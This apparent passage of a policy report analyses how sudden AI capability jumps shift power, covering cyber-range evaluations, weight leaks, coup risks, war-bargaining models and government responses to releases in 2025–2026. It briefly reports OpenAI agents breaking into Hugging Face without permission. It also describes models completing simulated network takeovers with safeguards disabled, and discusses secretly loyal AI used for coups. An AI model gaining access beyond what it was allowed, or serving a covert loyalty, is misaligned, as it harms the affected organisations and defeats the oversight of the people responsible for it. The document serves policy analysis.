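Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this with the arrival of the World Wide Web. The Web spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had telephone lines and computers, many with modems. Likewise, before ChatGPT, most non-physical work had moved onto computers, and chip factories were used to meeting surges in demand. People could ask ChatGPT a question without buying or rebuilding anything, unlike factory owners, who had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity.

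An interface can suddenly bring in users without changing how much they do with the model. Americans' use of generative AI in 2024 suggests this, since it took up only a small share of their working hours.

### Copying a model or a method

A company can shut down an interface, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in early 2023, and that March Stanford researchers used them to make Alpaca, the $600 model that roughly matched an OpenAI model in one narrow test. Alpaca had 7 billion parameters, while the OpenAI model had 175 billion. According to Clark, $500 went to example answers from OpenAI's model and $100 to fine-tuning.

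OpenAI's terms of service forbade using its model's answers to train a commercial competitor, but Clark pointed out that criminals wouldn't care. Meta and OpenAI had already paid for the expensive training, so anyone with the weights could repeat the cheap last step once somebody published the method.

This kind of copying helps open-weight models stay close behind the leading commercial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, a company's filters will offer only a few months of protection before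 an equally capable model is available without them.

### One model, many workers

Training a skilled person takes years, and training a second takes just as long. Once a developer has trained a model, the developer can run as many copies as its computers can handle, and every copy has the new skill on the same day.

The copies can also be cheap to run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a December 2026 test in which models broke into a simulated company network. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If $168 were typical, a hundred successful runs would cost about $17,000, and they could all take place at the same time.

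Someone who can run many copies of a model may not need it to be reliable. Suppose a model can break into 30% of networks of a certain kind. An attacker who wants one particular network will probably fail, but an attacker who doesn't care which one they enter can try a hundred and expect to get into about 30.

A hundred copies of one model are less useful than a hundred different experts, because they share the same blind spots and may all get stuck at the same place. They also need computing power, which can run short. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, its programming agent, worse at least three times.

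### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model completes each one with probability r. If the steps are independent and the model can't recover from a failure, then

chance of finishing = rⁿ

For a task of 32 steps, this gives the following results.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
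| 99.9% | 97% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% almost quadruples the chance of finishing a 32-step task, from about 19% to 73%, though someone who tested only single steps might call it a minor improvement. With 320 steps, 99% reliability gives only a 4% chance of finishing, and the model needs 99.9% to get back to about 73%. A task ten times as long requires an error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success.

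The philosopher Toby Ord applied a continuous version of this formula to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. It implies that an agent with a 50% time horizon of 70 hours could be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about one hour.

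Real agents depart from the formula because they can sometimes repair their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that newer models were much better at changing course after an error, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. If a model that is 95% reliable at each step repairs half of its failures, its effective reliability is 97.5%, and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 44%. But an agent can also become less reliable during a task, for example if it builds on an undetected early mistake.

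Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing and a 50% chance for a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. It will complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks. Ord's original formula would then predict 28% for four-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 44%, because it finishes most of the easy ones. It seems to grow more reliable over time even though its risk stays constant within each task.

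Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs, older results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure. The findings from the newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure grows over many steps. The table therefore poorly predicts how a particular agent will do, but small differences in reliability will still add up over a long task if most of the steps are necessary.

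### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development.

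| Model | AISI's report | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview got only about 40% further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it finished the attack three times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The two models were closer on isolated tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, which is broadly comparable to other leading models' results.

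Under the simple formula, an average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% reliability per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. Halving the error rate would therefore account for the whole difference in average progress. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 21% of the time and Mythos Preview about 46%, more often than either did. With only ten attempts, this shortfall could be bad luck, but a few unusually hard steps could also explain it. The models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, so some of the unfinished attempts had probably run out of tokens.

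The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the first and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. Both checkpoints had the same name, and AISI points out that a notable jump doesn't always require a new release. A company's model can therefore pass a threshold between two announcements.

Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

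AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two Astra models had solved it in all 23 of their completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given them more initial access than it intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

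The same step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks less abrupt in other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports that average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier. Scores on a test jump from zero to 100% if its difficulty falls between two models' abilities, and stay at zero if it is too hard for both.

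### The case for a steady trend

A wider measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows steady progress. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, it found a rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

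Thirteen models set a new record in that period, and all of them scored within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's trend line. The trend rises 14 points a year, so 2.2 points is less than two months of progress. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same thirteen scores, so they were bound to fall somewhat close to it, but a large jump by one model would still stand out.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, used the index to argue that the alarm over Mythos was misplaced. According to ClawdBytes's (2026) summary of his May 2026 post, he thought Mythos was on trend with earlier models, objected that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success, and attributed much of the model's improvement to the tools around it.

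Epoch AI's published table doesn't include Mythos, so we can't use it to confirm his claim. Even if he is right, an average over many subjects can hide a jump in one of them. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than that trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend or an isolated break. It couldn't measure how far ahead of the trend the models were, because its test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of them.

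### An older argument about sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues listed these abilities and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models. A popular example was three-digit addition, which models did badly until they reached a certain size and then suddenly did well.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the suddenness came from how researchers marked the answers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains the argument in a guide to the dispute. The usual tests gave no credit for an almost correct sum. When the Stanford researchers measured how close each answer was, they found smooth improvement, which they could use to predict the sudden rise in correct sums. As with the 32 steps, the probabilities multiply. A model that gets each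 digit of a three-digit answer right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 22% of the time, and at 90% per digit it gets 73%.

A committee of the US House of Representatives later wrote that this work had "debunked" the original paper. That went too far, because Wei and his colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues also never claimed that partial credit mattered more in practice, and in work such as accounting, an almost correct sum is of little use.

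CSET thought it mattered more whether anyone could predict a jump, since the Stanford researchers had chosen their smoother measures after the jumps were known. Forecasters had a mixed record. In 2021, participants in one forecasting competition badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tests a year later, but their next predictions were much more accurate.

AI capabilities were still hard to predict at the end of 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the Zero Energy cyber test to remain a challenge for much longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used it.

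### Who experiences a jump

Whether progress feels sudden depends partly on what a person can do without the model. An expert who can take over a 32-step attack at step 16 already gets some help from Claude Opus 4.6, and a little more from each later model. A beginner who can't do any of the steps gets no help until a model can do all 32, and then can suddenly carry out the whole attack.

How suddenly a release changes things also depends on how often people check what models can do. Researchers at OpenAI use each new model daily and can shift work to models gradually as they improve. Most organisations check much less often. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to review any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. A company that last assessed its risk in late 2025 did so before any model had finished even The Last Ones. By its next assessment, two models could repeatedly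 break into a better-protected network.

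## How could a sudden release shift the balance of power?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jack Clark thought the model mattered more politically than technically, and in *Import AI 321* he called it "hard power politics rendered via computation". One private company controlled the weights of a system that could do much of an office worker's job, and everyone else had to use it on the company's terms. Clark compared GPT-4 to a huge oil refinery at the start of the oil age. The oil companies' power had provoked a backlash that included antitrust law and, in his telling, the creation of intelligence services. He expected a similar backlash against AI.

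Like an oil refinery, a leading model costs so much that few firms can build one, and many other businesses come to rely on it. The history of Standard Oil also suggests that a backlash can take a long time. John D. Rockefeller founded the company in 1870, and the US Supreme Court didn't order its breakup until 1911. But models are easier to copy than refineries. Alpaca, an imitation of a leading model that cost about $600 to make, was early evidence that one firm's control might not last.

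Clark also discussed an essay by James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips thought that Western governments were giving private American firms control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He estimated that one Californian company was using at least 25 times the British state's total computing capacity to train a single model. He wanted Britain to buy a comparable supercomputer, take advice from people who had worked on leading models, and set up an elite public laboratory. Clark agreed. He warned that hard power developing outside government leads to either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state. In June, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote *A New National Purpose*, a report on AI published jointly by the former party leaders Tony Blair and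 William Hague.

A public laboratory would solve only part of the problem Phillips described. The government would have people who understand the models and can test them, but it would not control a private company's weights.

A release shifts power when some people gain more from it than others. Before the release, the developer has an advantage because only it can use the model. Afterwards, a country that adopts the model quickly can gain power relative to one that adopts it slowly. Even if everyone gets the model on the same day and uses it equally well, it may help attackers more than defenders.

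### What can a state demand from a firm?

A company with a model that nobody else can match decides who may use it, what it will refuse to do and when to withdraw it. A government that relied on such a model to defend its networks would have to accept the company's conditions or lose access. If several companies sold similar models, the government could switch to another one.

The government of the company's home country also has a strong position. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide or move abroad. The government can regulate them, tax them or, in an emergency, take them over. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise certain government orders over other customers'.

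A state can usually pay AI companies for access to their capabilities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point to US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, and think the government and these companies may develop closer ties. They add that foreign governments may assume such ties exist even if they don't. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power.

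However, a government can't demand an ability it doesn't know about. If a company's internal model is far better than its public one, officials may learn this only when the company tells them. They also need people who can run the model, and most of those people work for the company. Phillips's public laboratory would help with both problems.

Foreign governments have much less power over the company. They can fine it or ban its products, but a ban also deprives their own citizens of the model. A British hospital that relies on an American model therefore depends on both the company and the US government.

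### How long does a lead last?

Some writers expect that the first country or company to build a sufficiently advanced AI will dominate all the others. *AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, gives a strong version of this argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The first project to build it might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building the same thing. Forethought calls this speculative.

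Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but accept that a small lead in AI might grow into a large one.

Suppose one developer is four months ahead and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. If its rival continues at the old speed, the leader will be 16 months ahead after a year, measured in months of progress at the old speed. But the rival will reach the same model four months after the leader did, and can then speed up too. It will stay four months behind, although each of those months will contain twice as much progress. The leader can keep increasing its lead only if it stops the rival during those four months, or if the rival can't use its own model as well.

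Leads have been short so far, judging by open-weight models. These trail the best commercial models by about four months in general ability, according to Epoch AI, and by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to AISI. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so the lag is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. A developer's own staff can have a longer lead, because they have sometimes had a model one to six months before the public. Together, the two delays come to 5 to 13 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest figure, the staff's model could complete tasks 2.6 to 12 times as long as open-weight models could. This calculation is crude because the delays come from different years and different kinds of test.

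Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, Normal Tech, that leads are short because hundreds of thousands of people know how to develop AI. These people work for private companies, so nobody can keep the methods secret for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites others who think espionage would also make any advantage temporary.

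A lead helps only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a country needs both money and the ability to reorganise its forces to take up new weapons. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but long saw aircraft mainly as support for battleships, while the United States and Japan learned to build fleets around carriers.

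Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A technology with many uses makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, which requires many people with the skills to apply it. German firms led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, in Ding's view because it had a broad supply of mechanical engineers who spread new machinery through its factories. If AI works the same way, the adoption gap will affect national power more than the release gap. A country with slightly worse models could overtake the leader by using them more widely.

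In a column reprinted by News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the atomic bomb to argue that better thinking doesn't instantly give a country an army, a power grid or a supply chain. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. But the United States built those plants in about two years once it had decided to, so physical bottlenecks don't always cause decades of delay.

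A lead of 5 to 13 months is long enough to break into many computers, though too short to reorganise an economy and probably too short to rebuild an army.

### Ten flaws in a program

A model that is good at finding security flaws can help both the people who attack a program and the people who repair it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides put more effort into such a contest, the extra effort can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

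Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each independently find a share of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it found and the defender missed.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.1 |
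| 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

If both sides improve together from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, the attacker gains, because it finds many more flaws and the defender still misses half. If both reach 90%, the defender catches up, because few flaws remain. Who gets the better model first matters far more. The attacker has 8.1 usable flaws if it gets the model first, and 0.1 if the defender does.

This is the best argument for giving defenders early access, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Defenders often have the added advantages of seeing a program's source code and testing every new version before release. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws.

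The example is too favorable to defenders, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it. A software company may write a patch within days, but a hospital may not install it for months because it might break old equipment. If both sides find 90% of the flaws and the defender repairs only half of those it finds, the attacker can use about five flaws on average, compared with 0.9 if the defender repairs them all. A few months' early access therefore protects a company that updates its software automatically much better than it protects the hospital.

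Other kinds of attack may be even harder to defend against. Rendall and colleagues report a concern that AI could help states or terrorists invent new biological weapons. Early access to the model would help defenders less in this case, because a health service can't protect a population from a new disease with a software update.

### Ruling with fewer people

People who seize power illegally usually need help from many others, such as soldiers, police officers and officials, who may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse.

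*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, describes three ways AI might shift the balance of power. AI systems in the army or government might be loyal to one leader instead of the law. Whoever trains them might make them secretly loyal. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. This third case is the most dangerous form of the release gap, because a few people at a company, or a few officials working with it, could use an internal model to plan a coup or break into military systems before anyone else had a comparable model to defend themselves with.

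The episode's description gives the probability of an AI-enabled coup as about 10% over the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if the risk is constant. This figure is a judgement, since no such coup has ever happened.

Exclusive access to a model wouldn't be enough for most plotters, because a language model can't guard a parliament building or arrest a judge. Competitors would also probably catch up within months, and employees can leak information, as the insiders who spoke to Axios in November 2026 did. But a coup can succeed in days, so a rival model that arrives four months later may be too late to stop it.

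A president or prime minister who already controls an army would need much less from AI than a company would. The army can supply the force, and AI might replace some of the officials who would otherwise object. Phillips's proposal for greater state control of AI would reduce the power of private companies, but it could also give a head of government exclusive access to the best models. Courts, legislators and independent inspectors would have to know what those models could do and who was using them.

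### Why a declining state may fight early

A country that expects to fall behind has a reason to act before it does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two states would fight a destructive war when both could do better by agreeing in advance on roughly what it would decide. One reason they may fail to agree is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to lie about them. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a promise once it has grown stronger.

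The second problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 today to 0.2 tomorrow. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

Fighting today: 0.7 × 2 − c = 1.4 − c

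Peace, at most: 1 + (0.2 − c) = 1.2 − c

The 1 in the second line is the whole of today's prize, the most the rising state can give the declining state now. Tomorrow, the rising state will be stronger and will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − c. The rising state can promise today to offer more, but nobody can force it to keep that promise, so the declining state does better by fighting now.

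If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, peace can yield 1 + (0.5 − c) = 1.5 − c, which is better than fighting. The rising state's promise is still worthless, but today's payment is large enough to make up for the loss. In this example, peace can be better than fighting as long as the declining state's chance tomorrow is above 0.4.

The calculation assumes that both states know the probabilities, value tomorrow as much as today, and regard a 70% chance of a prize as worth 70% of it. They can divide each day's prize however they like, and the rising state makes the offers. War does the declining state the same amount of damage, c, on either day. The formula for peace holds only if c is no more than 0.2. Above that, the declining state would get nothing by fighting tomorrow, so peace is worth at most 1 to it, and it fights today only if c is below 0.4.

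The length of the future also matters. If there is a third day with another prize of 1, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and stays there, fighting on the first day yields 2.1 − c, while peace yields at most 2 − c. The same decline did not cause a war in the two-day example, but it does here because the declining state would be weaker for longer.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) allows the rising state to be more generous, credibly giving away everything except what it could secure by fighting. In the two-day example with a fall to 0.2, war is then worthwhile only if the two states' combined costs of war are less than 0.2. More generally, Powell argues that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A large and rapid shift is dangerous because the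 rising state has too little time to compensate its rival before becoming strong enough to break its promises.

Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where a temporarily strong group has a reason to use its strength before losing it. Short leads in AI carry a similar risk. A leader that expects to lose its advantage in six months has more reason to use it, even though a rival that expects to catch up by then has less reason to attack.

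Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. He also notes that a rising state may be able to avoid war by transferring some of its sources of power to its rival. A model is easier to transfer than an army, because the rising state can share a copy of the weights and keep using its own. But the copy would also give the rival any dangerous abilities the model had.

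### Can threats of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rival states to live with this danger, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If both sides know this, neither should dare to bid for dominance, provided they take steps to keep the arrangement stable.

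In the example above, sabotage is a less damaging form of war. Both sides would lose far more in a nuclear war than the prize is worth, so c is enormous and a declining state does better to accept the peace. An attacker might lose little by a cyberattack on a data centre, which makes attacking early attractive again. The advantage disappears if the attack fails or if the victim responds with missiles.

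Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where there is already a danger of war between China and the United States.

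The nuclear argument depends on whether AI could make a state safe from retaliation. Some analysts worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon has recently argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage would require several difficult technical conditions to all be met, because even a few surviving warheads could do unacceptable damage. But governments may not share this confidence, and a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same reason to act whether or not it is right.

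AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to a weakness in MAIM that follows from the overhang. A state can deter a bid for dominance only if it can see the bid coming, and progress in AI is hard to observe. A state can count missiles from satellites, but a satellite can't show what a model in a data centre can do. Even the model's developer may not know, because of the elicitation gap. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* similarly argues that MAIM never settles into a stable equilibrium and that its uncertainty invites miscalculation.

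Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why the stronger side can't always correct its rival's estimate by telling the truth. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100%, so the Russians refused concessions that might have prevented the war. If Japan had announced how good its army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. A state with a secret cyber ability has the same difficulty, because its rival would repair any flaw that the state revealed as proof.

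Patell and Guest suggest a different approach, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. The consequences that deter a country from breaking its promise today may not deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or leave office. Fearon's model covers only the first difficulty, because its states can grow stronger and so have a reason to break their promises, but they never change their aims.

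But they think modest reassurance may still help, because rivals don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would abuse that advantage. If the advantage would last only until others caught up, a promise of restraint would have to hold only until then, which seems more realistic than a permanent one.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race might have no winner, because states in a hurry may neglect safety and lose control of the AI they build. They therefore recommend that the United States put safety first and avoid provoking China, which in their view does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

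### Capability is not power

In an essay for Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption behind most of these scenarios, that a sufficiently capable AI makes its owner powerful. They argue that people often confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do in the right conditions, but the system's effects also depend on what people connect it to, what they permit it to do and how they use it.

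They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it changed the war within weeks. AGI has no such test, because no particular level of ability marks the point where everything changes, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. They think neither businesses nor governments need to do anything if a company announces that it has built AGI. They also reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control.

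A strong objection to the claim that a single release could make one country dominant is that people would still have to build the factories, train the soldiers and persuade firms to change how they work. This also explains why the same model could make one country much stronger but barely strengthen another.

Slow adoption offers little protection where a model can gain access by itself without permission, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An attacker with a good enough model doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it, because the organisation's computers are already connected to the internet. In such cases, the ability to break in is itself a way of gaining power.

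## How did governments react to the jumps of 2025 and 2026?

Three releases test the claim that a sudden jump in ability shifts power. DeepSeek released R1 to everyone in January 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group. All three concern the release gap, because the main issue in each was who outside the company could use an ability, and when. Mythos Preview changed what governments did more than the other two. Much of the politics of autumn 2026 followed accidents with AI agents rather than any release.

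### DeepSeek R1: a model for everyone

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Anyone could download R1 or use it in a free app, and it displayed its reasoning, so many people saw a model reason for the first time. OpenAI charged for o1 and hid most of that model's reasoning.

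A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, and investors feared that developers would now need fewer of them. They cited the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, leaving out its earlier research and experiments. It had published the figure in December, so investors were probably reacting more to the sudden attention than to new information.

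Governments mostly reacted to DeepSeek's app. By early February 2025, Italy's data-protection authority had blocked it, and Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices over privacy or security concerns. People could still download the weights of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. On 31 January OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model, o3-mini, which it had already announced in December.

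The longer argument was about export controls. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Critics said R1 proved that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that R1 was in line with the usual fall in costs, and that much better models would still need enormous numbers of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money. Both sides may have been partly right, because controls can make catching up more expensive without preventing it.

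The US government tightened its controls on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. But the licensed chips were still not selling in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

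On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. R1 was almost two years old by then, so the new limits are weak evidence about its effect. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes another source of pressure, a backlash over the administration's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations groundless.

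### Mythos Preview: a model for chosen defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to large technology firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Britain's AISI also tested Mythos Preview.

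Within days, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting about the risks. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht says that small banks' worries about cybersecurity drew Bessent into AI policy. Leicht expects other officials with little background in technology to get involved the same way, after calls from people whom AI threatens.

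The next dispute was over who else could use the model. Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations to Glasswing, but the administration stopped it. Leicht points out that no law gave the administration this power. Officials told companies they wanted a say in decisions affecting security. The companies complied, partly because they feared harsher measures and partly because their own models alarmed them.

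The government then intervened in ordinary commercial releases. It told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models and put sweeping export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took the model off the market. Leicht thinks officials overreacted because they felt left out. Officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after several rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so the model can refuse them.

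Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, started to turn these improvised arrangements into a procedure. Leicht expects it to make the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a centre of power in AI policy, because the agency will decide which models are a national-security matter. Companies can voluntarily show such models to the government before anyone else, and officials then have four weeks to consider a release. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, fought an earlier version of the order but won only a slight delay and a shorter review. Leicht predicts officials will rarely need to forbid a release, because they can delay it by taking longer over the tests.

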